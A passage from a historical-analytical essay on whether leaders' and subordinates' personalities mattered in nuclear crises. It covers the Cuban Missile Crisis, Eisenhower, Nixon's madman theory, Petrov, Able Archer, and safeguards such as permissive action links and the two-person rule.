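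The advisers still contributed. Thompson's argument persuaded Kennedy to try the offer of 26 October, and Rusk's condition of secrecy made the trade acceptable to the people in the Oval Office. Welch and Blight treat Thompson as the one member who judged the Soviets correctly, but Stern calls his advice erratic and notes that he opposed the trade throughout. Khrushchev was promised both that the United States would not invade Cuba and that it would remove the Jupiters, so his acceptance alone cannot settle whether Thompson was right that the first promise would be enough. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali report that Khrushchev had decided to accept Kennedy's public terms before he heard about the Jupiters. If so, the trade may have been unnecessary, but Kennedy had no way of knowing that, and giving up fifteen obsolete missiles was a small concession to reduce the risk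 of war.

### Slow messages and the hotline

Some of the confusion on 27 October arose because messages took so long. Khrushchev's private letter took about twelve hours to reach Washington from the American embassy in Moscow, including transmission and translation. McNamara complained the next morning that Khrushchev had changed the deal before the Americans had even translated the first letter. Dobrynin sent his coded cables by Western Union, whose messenger collected them from his embassy by bicycle. On 28 October Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Moscow radio so that it would reach Kennedy sooner.

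The two governments signed an agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. The "hotline" was a pair of teleprinters, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of mistranslation, and written messages gave leaders time to consult before replying. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio link through Tangier served as backup. With such a line, Kennedy would have had both letters sooner, but he would still have had to guess which one Khrushchev meant. Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

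## What the leader's personality changes

Kennedy's advisers hardly discussed why Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba, and for decades historians had little evidence of his reasons because the Kremlin kept its records closed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Fursenko and Naftali read the notes that Vladimir Malin, an aide to Khrushchev, had taken at meetings of the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party. Thomas Blanton, introducing an English translation for the Cold War International History Project (2024), calls the notes about as close to a Soviet version of Kennedy's tapes as anyone is likely to get. Malin wrote in shorthand and left out a great deal, but his notes show that Khrushchev proposed the reckless missile deployment in May 1962 and abandoned it five months later.

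### Sending the missiles

Khrushchev put his plan to the Presidium on 21 May, the day after he returned from Bulgaria. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962) records it in a few lines. The Soviet Union would sign a defence treaty with Castro, secretly station nuclear missiles in Cuba under Soviet command, and announce it afterwards. "This will be an offensive policy," he said. Eighteen men attended, more than belonged to ExComm. On 24 May they approved the operation "entirely and unanimously", provided that Castro agreed, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum* (1962).

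At least one of Khrushchev's colleagues had doubts about the plan. Anastas Mikoyan, a deputy premier who had negotiated the first Soviet agreements with Castro, warned that Castro would refuse the missiles and that the Americans would find them, according to his son Sergo. Khrushchev sensibly sent a delegation to Cuba to check both points. Castro agreed to take the missiles. Sergei Biryuzov, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, travelled disguised as an agricultural expert and was responsible for finding out whether they could be hidden.

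*Blundering on the Brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) describes Biryuzov as an artilleryman who knew little about missiles. He told Khrushchev that Cuba's palm trees would hide the missiles. In July Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, flew over the chosen areas and saw that the palms stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered only a sixteenth of the ground. He and other officers told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

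Cuba's safety and the American lead in missiles gave any Soviet leader in 1962 reasons to act, but the secrecy was Khrushchev's idea. He could have announced the defence treaty first, and on 22 October he regretted not publishing it. A Cuban leader quoted in *Mikoyan talks* recalled Khrushchev saying that Kennedy would have to accept the missiles once they were in place.

### Taking them back

On 22 October Moscow learned that Kennedy was about to make an important speech. Khrushchev had the Presidium's members telephoned at about seven in the evening, according to *Night Session of the Presidium of the Central Committee, 22–23 October 1962* (Fursenko, 2006). They met at ten, four hours before the broadcast. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, guessed that the speech was an election stunt and doubted that the Americans would attack at once. Khrushchev agreed, but saw that if they did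 attack and Soviet troops responded, the fighting could grow into a large war. "We do not want to unleash a war," he said, according to the National Security Archive's *Protocol No. 60* (2022). He had wanted to intimidate the United States and keep it away from Cuba.

He then went through the possible responses. One was to let the Cubans claim the weapons as their own. Another was to fire tactical nuclear weapons at an American landing while holding back the missiles that could reach American cities. Malinovsky advised waiting until one in the morning, in case the Americans treated a Soviet move as grounds for using nuclear weapons. According to Fursenko, Mikoyan played a critical part in that night's outcome by manoeuvring within a group that avoided open disagreement.

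About an hour before the broadcast, Khrushchev received the text of the speech and learned that he faced a blockade, not an invasion. The Presidium recalled the ships still carrying weapons to Cuba but let four submarines continue. Blanton adds that Khrushchev forbade his commanders on the island to use nuclear weapons without direct orders from Moscow.

On 25 October Khrushchev told his colleagues that they might have to dismantle the missiles in return for a promise not to attack Cuba. He denied that this was capitulation, because "if we fire, they will also fire." He joked that Kennedy was so frightened that he slept with a wooden knife, like a novice bear hunter expecting to have to clean his trousers. But according to the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he also admitted, "We began and got cold feet." His colleagues all endorsed the proposal.

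Two days later Khrushchev asked for more. The Americans still had not attacked, and he thought they had reconsidered. He told the Presidium not to be obstinate about removing the missiles, but said that if the United States also gave up its bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "we will end up victorious." He dictated the letter to Kennedy himself, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, and dropped Pakistan before Moscow radio broadcast the text. On 28 October, when an American attack seemed much closer, he accepted Kennedy's terms. He had already ordered retaliation if the Americans struck. Malin's notes for that day, also in the archive, mention no proposal to strike first.

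Khrushchev raised his demands when he thought an attack was less likely and lowered them when he thought it was more likely. A leader who was simply impulsive would not have adjusted his demands so closely to the danger.

### Castro's letter

Castro drew a very different conclusion from the same crisis. On the night of 26–27 October, in a bunker beneath the Soviet embassy in Havana, he drafted a message telling Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He wrote that an air strike was more likely, but that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must not give them the chance to strike it first with nuclear weapons. In the JFK Library's translation, an invasion "would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever." The Russian copy, translated as *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), is milder and calls it only the right moment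 to consider doing so.

The Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, asked Castro whether he meant that the Soviet Union should strike first. According to *Dark Beyond Darkness* (Blight and Lang, 2018), Castro answered that under certain circumstances it should, and that if the Americans attacked Cuba, "we should wipe them off the face of the earth." On 30 October Khrushchev wrote back that such a strike would have started a thermonuclear world war. Castro replied that he had meant a response to an invasion already under way. The wording of his original letter supports this, but he was still asking for a nuclear attack on a country that might have used only conventional weapons.

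Castro's letter can't have caused the Soviet retreat, because Khrushchev had already proposed on 25 October, before Castro wrote it, that the missiles be dismantled. The letter may have made him hurry. It also doesn't prove that Castro was irrational. A Pentagon paper from July 1962 had listed staging a provocation and overthrowing him by force as a serious option. When McNamara read such documents in 1989, he said that in a Cuban leader's place he might have expected an invasion too. Castro thought he was about to lose his country, and he had much less to bargain with than Khrushchev, who could give up the missiles in Cuba without losing the Soviet Union.

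Still, Castro's temperament probably changed what happened to other nuclear weapons. Moscow had secretly planned to leave more than a hundred tactical weapons in Cuba after the crisis. Mikoyan's son Sergo, drawing on his father's cables from Havana, writes in *The Soviet Cuban Missile Crisis* that Castro's defiance in November made the Soviet leaders change their minds. If Castro had been more compliant, the weapons might have stayed in Cuba.

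### How one temperament can produce both choices

A fixed trait cannot by itself explain why Khrushchev gambled in May and retreated in October, because the trait was the same both times. But it can if his beliefs about the danger changed. Suppose he would accept a risk of war of up to 2%. In May, he might have put the chance of early discovery at 10% and the chance that discovery would lead to war at 5%:

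0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

In an invented example, Khrushchev will accept at most a 2% risk of war. Sending missiles to Cuba carries a risk well below that, so he sends them. By late October the Americans have found them, and refusing to remove them might carry a 10% risk, so he takes them out. A leader can therefore be reckless and then prudent without any change in his appetite for risk.

In this model, the important mistake was estimating the chance of early discovery at 10%. Khrushchev got it wrong because he sent someone unsuited to the job and because officers' objections did not reach him. His personality may have mattered more through this mistake than through any taste for danger. He liked bold schemes, pushed them through quickly, and led a committee that avoided contradicting him. *Khrushchev's Cold War*, by Fursenko and Naftali, portrays even the Kremlin leadership as hostage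 to his "unstable and mercurial personality", according to the Hudson Institute's summary.

Khrushchev probably mattered more in May 1962 than in October, judging by what his plausible replacements might have done. Mikoyan would probably not have sent the missiles. Frol Kozlov or Leonid Brezhnev might have helped Cuba in some other way, since only Khrushchev seems to have suggested missiles. When his colleagues removed him in October 1964, a report drafted for the occasion attacked his adventure in Cuba. But they had voted unanimously for the deployment, so their later criticism is poor evidence of what they thought in 1962.

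The retreat depended less on Khrushchev himself than the decision to send the missiles had. Once the choice was between losing face and risking the destruction of the Soviet Union, most of his plausible replacements would have wanted a way out. But they might have taken longer to find one, and a few days' delay could have been disastrous. Naftali (2004) points out that both leaders ignored incidents that "more aggressive men" might have treated as a pretext for war. Khrushchev also had the standing to call a retreat a success without anyone in the room objecting. He could withdraw the missiles quickly because his colleagues deferred to him, as they had when he sent them without a proper debate.

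### Eisenhower's refusals

Eisenhower, by contrast, repeatedly turned down his advisers' plans for using nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1954 communist forces were besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured American air strikes, and officials discussed using atomic bombs. At the end of April Eisenhower's national security assistant, Robert Cutler, brought him the idea, and he rejected it. According to the biographer Stephen Ambrose, Eisenhower told Cutler that the United States could not use "those awful things" on Asians twice in ten years. The refusal is better established than the quotation, because an archivist at the Eisenhower Library later cast doubt on Ambrose's claims about his interviews with Eisenhower.

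Later that year China began shelling islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Most of the Joint Chiefs wanted to defend them, which could have meant bombing the mainland, but Eisenhower declined. When China shelled the islands again in 1958, American commanders expected to need nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields early in any fighting. Eisenhower insisted that American forces begin with conventional weapons and that any use of nuclear weapons have his approval.

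Eisenhower spoke about nuclear weapons without apparent horror. In 1953 he told the National Security Council that atomic weapons might be cheaper than conventional ones in Korea, and in March 1955 he told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". He may have been bluffing in public, but he had no reason to bluff his own council. His behaviour when someone needed a decision from him is better evidence of his attitude than either remark.

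Eisenhower's career clearly helped, because a general who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe could overrule the Joint Chiefs without worrying that the public would trust them over him. It is less clear that a different president would have used the bomb. Truman, who had no such standing, had not used it in Korea. In 1954 Eisenhower also made intervention in Vietnam depend on support from Congress and Britain, and Britain refused. The best case for a leader effect is Nixon, his vice president, who was more willing to intervene in Vietnam in the spring of 1954 and came close to replacing Eisenhower when he had a heart attack in September 1955. Yet Nixon did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam when he was president either.

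### Nixon's pretence of madness

Nixon tried to make others think he might use nuclear weapons. H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, remembered Nixon explaining his "Madman Theory", which was to convince North Vietnam that he "might do anything to stop the war." The strategists Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg had worked out the logic some years before. A sensible leader's threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be ruinous for him too. An opponent who suspects the leader is not sensible has more reason to give in.

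In October 1969, Nixon ordered a secret military alert to try to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam. Late that month, bombers armed with nuclear weapons patrolled the far north. The commanders who carried out the orders did not know the reason for them. William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball found in *Nixon's Nuclear Specter* (2015) that Moscow noticed the alert but did nothing useful for Nixon. The Soviet Union and China were close to war over their border at the time, so Soviet officers could easily have connected the alert with China.

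The theory also has a flaw that is easy to see in symbols. Let *S* be what the opponent would lose by giving in, *C* the damage from an attack, *p* the chance of an attack if it refuses, and *q* the chance of an attack even if it gives in. The opponent gains by giving in only if

(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *S*

Pretending to be mad raises *p*, the chance that a leader attacks if the opponent defies the threat. But a convincing madman might attack anyway, so it also raises *q*, the chance of attack if the opponent complies. If *p* rises from 1% to 5% while *q* rises from 0 to 4%, defiance still adds only one percentage point to the risk, so the threat is no more persuasive, but an attack is more likely. The political scientist Roseanne McManus tested this "madman theory" on leaders with a reputation for madness and reported in 2021 that the reputation generally weakened deterrence, although it sometimes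 helped in a crisis.

Nixon's secret nuclear alert, meant to frighten Moscow, is one of the better examples of a leader's personality mattering. Hubert Humphrey lost the 1968 election to Nixon by less than one percentage point of the popular vote, and it is hard to imagine him ordering such an alert. Having Nixon in office rather than Humphrey made a difference, but mostly by adding risk.

### An alert without the president

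Four years later, a group of officials raised the alert level without Nixon. Israel was winning a war against Egypt and Syria. On the evening of 24 October 1973, the Soviet leader, Brezhnev, wrote to Nixon that the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone if the United States would not join it in sending troops to enforce a ceasefire. Kissinger, by then both secretary of state and national security adviser, met the defense secretary, the director of the CIA, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a few White House staff in the Situation Room. Shortly before midnight, they put American forces worldwide on DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness.

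Nixon was upstairs, apparently asleep. He had fired the Watergate prosecutor four days earlier, and Congress was discussing impeachment. Alexander Haig, his chief of staff, advised Kissinger not to wake him. The country had no vice president because Spiro Agnew had resigned two weeks before. The officials sent their reply to Brezhnev in Nixon's name. Nixon later claimed to have approved the alert, but little in the records of that night supports this.

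The episode is a poor test of what changes when the leader is removed and the group stays the same, because Nixon might have ordered the same alert and Kissinger's own temperament dominated the meeting. But Nixon's condition affected the decision even in his absence. Some of those present thought Moscow was testing a president who seemed paralysed by scandal, and this gave them a reason to respond more forcefully than they would have for a president in command.

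Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Kremlin's discussions, wrote that the leadership had not intended to send an army and was puzzled by the alert. Brezhnev chose to ignore it. The group had misread him, and its gamble depended on his personality, because a leader with a quicker temper might have answered with an alert of his own.

### Leaders in large samples

One objection to cases like these is that situations select leaders and then limit what they can do. A country that expects war may choose a hawk, and a country with violent neighbours may produce former guerrillas who want a bomb. In either case, the leader's character would correlate with the decision without causing it. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the psychology of statesmen, asked in 2013 how anyone would know whether leaders matter, since nobody can rerun a crisis with a different leader.

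The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found a way around part of this problem in 2005. When a leader dies of an illness or in an accident, the timing usually has nothing to do with how the country is doing. They compared economic growth in the years before and after 57 such deaths since the Second World War. Growth changed by more than chance would explain. A leader one standard deviation better than average added about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country 16% richer after a decade. The effect appeared in autocracies, especially those with few checks on the leader, but Jones and Olken could not detect one in democracies.

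In a second study in 2009, they compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed, because a bullet's path is close to random once the gun has fired. In almost 300 attempts since 1875, assassins killed 59 leaders. Successful attempts on autocrats made a move to democracy about 13 percentage points more likely than failed ones. The results for war were less clear. Killing a leader seemed to intensify small conflicts and perhaps to shorten large ones.

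These are good answers to the claim that situations choose leaders. They are less direct evidence about nuclear decisions, since the first study measured growth and the second had few wars to work with. The difference between autocracies and democracies may also be misleading here. Democratic leaders seem to matter less for growth because legislatures, courts and ministries also shape economic policy. Hardly any of those checks apply to an American president deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon, so in that decision he may have more in common with the autocrats in the sample.

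For *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis collected the backgrounds of more than 2,400 heads of government and state between 1875 and 2004, including their military service, education, childhood and time as rebels. They looked for links between these backgrounds and starting military disputes, allowing for features of the country such as its power and type of government. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start conflicts. Horowitz and his colleagues argue that these leaders had learned to see force as a normal tool without learning how much harm it does. Yet Eisenhower, a career officer who never fought on the front line, repeatedly refused to escalate, so a background like this is a weak guide to how any one person will act.

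In another 2015 study, Horowitz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that former rebels were more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons. They suggest that people who have fought a government and won are used to long odds and reluctant to trust anyone else with their security. They controlled for outside threats and other known causes of proliferation. But only about twenty countries have seriously pursued the bomb, and the controls may miss factors that make a country more likely both to have a revolution and to want nuclear weapons. A large relative increase can also leave the absolute chance low. If a rebel past tripled a leader's chance of starting a weapons programme from 1% to 3%, 97 out of 100 former rebels would still never start one.

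In *Indispensable* (2012), Gautam Mukunda turned the selection argument into a theory of when leaders matter. He argued that parties and governments normally filter candidates over many years, and that those who pass are so alike that replacing one with another changes little. The leaders who matter are those who skipped the filter because they rose quickly, inherited the job or took over in an emergency. They can be much better or much worse than a normal leader. Mukunda sorted American presidents by their years in high office and found that the less filtered ones tended to cluster at the top and bottom of historians' rankings. The rankings are a weak measure, since historians rate presidents partly by the crises they happened to face.

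Khrushchev is a difficult case for Mukunda's theory. He had spent more than forty years in the Communist Party and had survived Stalin's inner circle, which was about as severe a filter as any politician has faced, but it mainly removed people who threatened Stalin. A long career therefore guarantees only that a leader has the traits his superiors selected for, which may not include caution with nuclear weapons.

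### Overconfidence and loyal advisers

Some of the relevant biases are common to nearly everyone, but how far anyone corrects them varies from leader to leader. McDermott (2026) discusses four in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*. Overconfidence is being more confident than accurate. The planning fallacy is underestimating how long a project will take and what will go wrong. The illusion of validity is trusting a prediction because the evidence makes a neat story. The prominence effect is choosing by whichever consideration seems most important, such as national security, and neglecting the others.

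Overconfidence persists where people get little feedback. Weather forecasters predict rain well because they find out the next day whether they were right, but they do worse with hurricanes, which are rare. Leaders facing a nuclear crisis have almost no previous results to learn from. McDermott reports that overconfident players in war games were more likely to attack, and that the tendency was stronger among men.

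She argues that these biases do most harm under personalist leaders, who control the state themselves and face few institutional checks. Such leaders prize loyalty over competence, so the people around them either don't know the risks or don't dare to mention them. These leaders have also reached the top by trusting their instincts, often against the odds, which teaches them to keep relying on those instincts. She expects new technologies, including AI, to make this worse, because few people understand them and uncertainty leaves more room for optimism.

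The story of the palm trees fits this account well. But most of the experiments McDermott relies on involved ordinary volunteers, and her claim about dictators is largely an inference from the weakness of the checks on them. Jessica Weeks's 2012 comparison of authoritarian governments gives that claim some support. She found that personalist and military regimes started more conflicts than democracies did, while civilian regimes whose elites could punish the leader were no more warlike than democracies. The Soviet Union after Stalin belonged to this last group. The Presidium could punish Khrushchev, but did so only two years after the missiles had gone to Cuba.

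McDermott's suggested remedies include asking people to consider other explanations for an opponent's behaviour and to think explicitly about why they might be wrong. These take little effort and probably help, but they depend on the leader wanting to hear the answers.

### Malevolent leaders

Some leaders may not want to avoid disaster, or may care much less about avoiding it than most people do. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, focuses on people with high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism. Its main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Althaus and Baumann argue that ruthlessness and skill at manipulation help such people gain power, especially in times of upheaval. Once in power, they may be more willing to start wars and harder to remove. Althaus and Baumann worry most about such a person controlling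 a technology that would make their rule permanent, such as advanced AI.

The nuclear record gives this argument only limited support. Stalin had the bomb from 1949 and Mao from 1964, and both avoided an all-out war with the United States. Two cases are far too few to show that a third tyrant would be cautious, but a cruel leader who wants to stay alive and in power can still be deterred. The argument is stronger when deterrence fails, for instance if a leader is dying or believes the other side cannot retaliate, possibilities that McDermott also raises.

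Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests for malevolent traits that are hard to fake, since a skilled manipulator will not answer a questionnaire honestly. Even an excellent test would miss other kinds of dangerous leader. Khrushchev had taken part in Stalin's purges, but in 1962 he did not want a war and told his colleagues so in private. He nearly caused one because he believed that palm trees would hide his missiles and nobody told him otherwise.

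## What people below the leaders did with their orders

On 27 October 1962, soldiers, sailors and airmen did several things that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had decided on. Some acted before a leader could decide, and others carried out orders in ways their superiors had not intended. At least one may have stopped a nuclear weapon from being fired.

### Two spy planes

The Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, had told his air defence units not to fire without his explicit confirmation. When an American U-2 crossed the island that morning, Pliyev was ill and his deputies could not reach him. Two generals gave the order to fire, and the missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser writes in *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025) that the deputies acted in what they saw as good faith. Their units had long rehearsed on the assumption that bombers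 follow reconnaissance planes, and the men had spent a sleepless night expecting an invasion. Castro had already ordered his own forces to fire on American planes and, according to Dobbs, had persuaded the Soviets to do the same. Kennedy's advisers assumed that the order to fire on the U-2 had come from Moscow.

Another U-2 pilot, Charles Maultsby, had left Alaska for the North Pole to collect air samples, which the United States used to track Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights dazzled him, and he strayed over the Soviet Far East for about ninety minutes. Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, and American fighters to protect him. The American fighters carried nuclear missiles, which ground crews loaded routinely at the higher state of alert. The Joint Chiefs did not know this, according to a press report on the National Security Archive's website (2022). Dobbs calculates that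 the air force's Strategic Air Command took an hour and a half to tell McNamara that the plane was in Soviet airspace. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that such a flight could "push us to a fateful step."

Kennedy complained that there was always somebody who "doesn't get the word". Glaeser thinks Kennedy misdiagnosed the problem, because nobody had given an order that could be missed. The flight had been scheduled before the crisis, and neither Kennedy nor his advisers knew such flights were continuing.

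### Why leaders lose control

Glaeser argues that leaders should expect to lose some control whenever they move forces from barracks into the field. In peacetime, officers depend on the official chain of command for approval and promotion. In the field, they fear a real enemy, hear more from the officers beside them than from distant headquarters, and care more about getting the job done as they see it than about following regulations. In 1962 each leader thought the other had full control of his forces, so a frightened general's decision could look like a message from the rival government.

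Glaeser thinks stricter discipline would not solve the problem, because an army that can act only on orders from the centre is helpless once its communications fail. He adds that judgement is sometimes better at the top and sometimes lower down, and nobody can know in advance which.

This explains why subordinates had a choice, but not why they chose well or badly. In one of Glaeser's examples, an American missile crew on Okinawa appears to have received a launch order the same day. The local commander noticed that the order did not match the state of alert and demanded confirmation, and his superiors withdrew it. The story rests on oral accounts that no document has yet confirmed.

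### The tactical weapons in Cuba

Dobbs counts 98 tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba. Kennedy did not know about them. McNamara had told him that 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians were on the island, but there were actually 43,000 Soviet troops. At the height of the crisis, troops commanded by a major moved nuclear cruise missiles to within fifteen miles of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

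On 22 October, Khrushchev formally forbade his commanders to fire nuclear weapons without direct orders from Moscow. It is less clear what Pliyev had understood before then. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, claimed in 1992 that Khrushchev had told Pliyev he could use the tactical weapons against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. Soviet staff officers drafted a written order to that effect in September 1962, but the defence minister never signed it.

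The formal rule might not have mattered much in a battle. Glaeser distinguishes the authority to fire a weapon from the ability to fire it, and commanders often have to hand over the ability much earlier. Dobbs writes that if military communications had broken down, the officer in charge of each battery would have had effective control of its warheads. The bombing the Joint Chiefs wanted would probably have caused such a breakdown. Khrushchev was relying on obedience, but five days after his order two generals in Cuba ignored a standing order about anti-aircraft missiles.

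### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Arctic on 1 October for the Cuban port of Mariel. Unknown to the US Navy, each carried one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. McNamara had instructed the navy to drop practice depth charges, which made a loud bang, as a signal for submerged submarines to surface. Washington sent Moscow a description of the signal, but the submarine captains told the National Security Archive (2012) that they never received it.

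Not all the Americans kept to McNamara's instructions either. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, recalled in 2002 that his crew resented having to use only practice charges. They stuffed hand grenades into toilet roll tubes, which held the pins down until the cardboard fell apart in the water. The grenades then exploded next to the submarine's hull.

In the popular version of events on B-59, one man vetoed a nuclear launch. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) describes a vote in which two of the three senior officers wanted to fire and Vasili Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) also says Arkhipov withheld consent that the captain needed, but adds that the details are controversial.

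None of the submariners' accounts includes a vote. The main source of the story is Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he places the crisis underwater, after about four hours of explosions. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. He shouted that war might already have started and ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. But he "was able to rein in his wrath", and after consulting Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, he decided to surface.

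Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described a crisis after the boat had surfaced. An American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and then fired its cannon. Savitsky was too shocked to give any orders, and once he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov said that Savitsky could easily have ordered an emergency dive by instinct, and that once they were underwater nobody would have wondered whether the plane had been aiming at them. He did not mention any role of his own, and he mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting the headline of a newspaper article he was criticizing. Since he was defending the navy's reputation, his silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

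Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive, a private research institute, has collected most of the other evidence. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concluded that conditions on board might more than once have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons. In 2012 she interviewed Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded one of the other submarines. In his account (National Security Archive, 2022), Savitsky thought the plane was attacking and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer blocking the narrow stairway kept him from getting below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

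Ketov was not on B-59, so his account is second-hand. The torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov were on board, and both confirmed that Savitsky ordered the dive and called for the torpedo, though neither saw what happened on the tower. According to a Peace News summary of the historian Serhii Plokhy's use of their accounts, Savitsky gave the order twice, once underwater and once after surfacing, and Arkhipov shouted down to stop preparations that had already begun. This account contradicts the claim that the order got no further than the tower. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

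There is no agreement on whose permission Savitsky needed either:

- The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who first published Orlov's story, wrote that only a direct order from the defence minister could authorise a nuclear torpedo, as Isachenkov (2002), in *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*, reported.
- The National Security Archive's 2012 account says that captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.
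- Savranskaya says that two other officers would have had to confirm the captain's order.
- On another of the submarines, B-130, the officer guarding the torpedo told his captain that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters. According to Burr and Blanton, the captain had ordered the torpedo prepared to impress the political officer, and he then told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it, because it would have destroyed their own submarine too.

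The evidence supports a more modest story than the popular one. Savitsky probably did call for the nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped calm him by pointing out what the Americans were doing. If two officers had to confirm a launch, Arkhipov could have refused, but there is no evidence that Savitsky ever formally asked him. Arkhipov, who happened to be travelling on B-59, also had more standing than a typical dissenter because he was chief of staff of the whole submarine brigade.

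### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow where officers monitored the satellites used to detect American missile launches. He had no weapon to fire. When the computer reported one launch and then four more, he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained to the journalist David Hoffman that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars had picked up nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

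If Petrov had reported a real attack, the warning would have gone to the General Staff and perhaps to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who was seriously ill. The warning could not have launched anything by itself. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no decision to use nuclear weapons could rest on a single warning system, and that radars and other sources would have had to confirm an attack. The mission had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and the radars would have found no missiles. Petrov's judgement probably spared his superiors several minutes of believing that an attack might be on its way, when they could have made a mistake. The alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad.

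Petrov thought another officer might have passed the alarm on. He said his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and he was the only one with a civilian education. He may have been right, but he was judging his own importance, and a colleague would have seen the same five reported missiles and empty radar screens.

### Perroots and Able Archer

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw reports of this. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether American forces should raise their own alert. Perroots advised him to wait and keep watching.

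If Minter had raised the alert, Soviet officers would have seen real forces getting ready under cover of a simulated war, which was just what they feared. Perroots did not know how worried they were. Historians still disagree about how worried they were, and he learned of the more alarming evidence only afterwards. In a letter of January 1989, he wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised had he known of it at the time, so better intelligence might have led him to a worse decision. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that he and his colleagues had acted correctly, but on instinct and without proper guidance.

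### Locks and second officers

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code held by a higher headquarters. Later types also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed in NATO countries in June 1962, four months before the missile crisis. They stop a thief, an ally's soldiers or a frightened local commander from using a weapon. If B-59's torpedo had carried one, Savitsky could still have given his order, but nobody on board could have armed the torpedo without a code from Moscow.

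A code lock does not protect against a mistaken order from a leader, because the codes come with the order. It also would not have prevented either U-2 incident. It gives an enemy a reason to attack headquarters first, since nobody else can release the codes. For years the US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles because a submarine might be out of contact when it needed to fire. People can also defeat a lock by making the code easy. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the air force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, but the air force denied it.

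The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to launch one alone. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach, and normally a second centre must also send a launch command. This guards against one officer who is mad, malicious or confused. It works less well if both officers make the same mistake. Suppose each would wrongly agree to fire once in 100 alarms. If they judge independently, the chance that both agree is

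0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

But if the second officer goes along half the time once the first has made the mistake, it is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200

A second person helps most when he has information of his own. The officers of B-59 had heard the same explosions and breathed the same bad air, so a rule requiring their agreement would have been a weaker safeguard than it seems. But in Ketov's story, the outcome depended on Arkhipov being able to see something that Savitsky, on his way below, could not.

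### Character, training or luck

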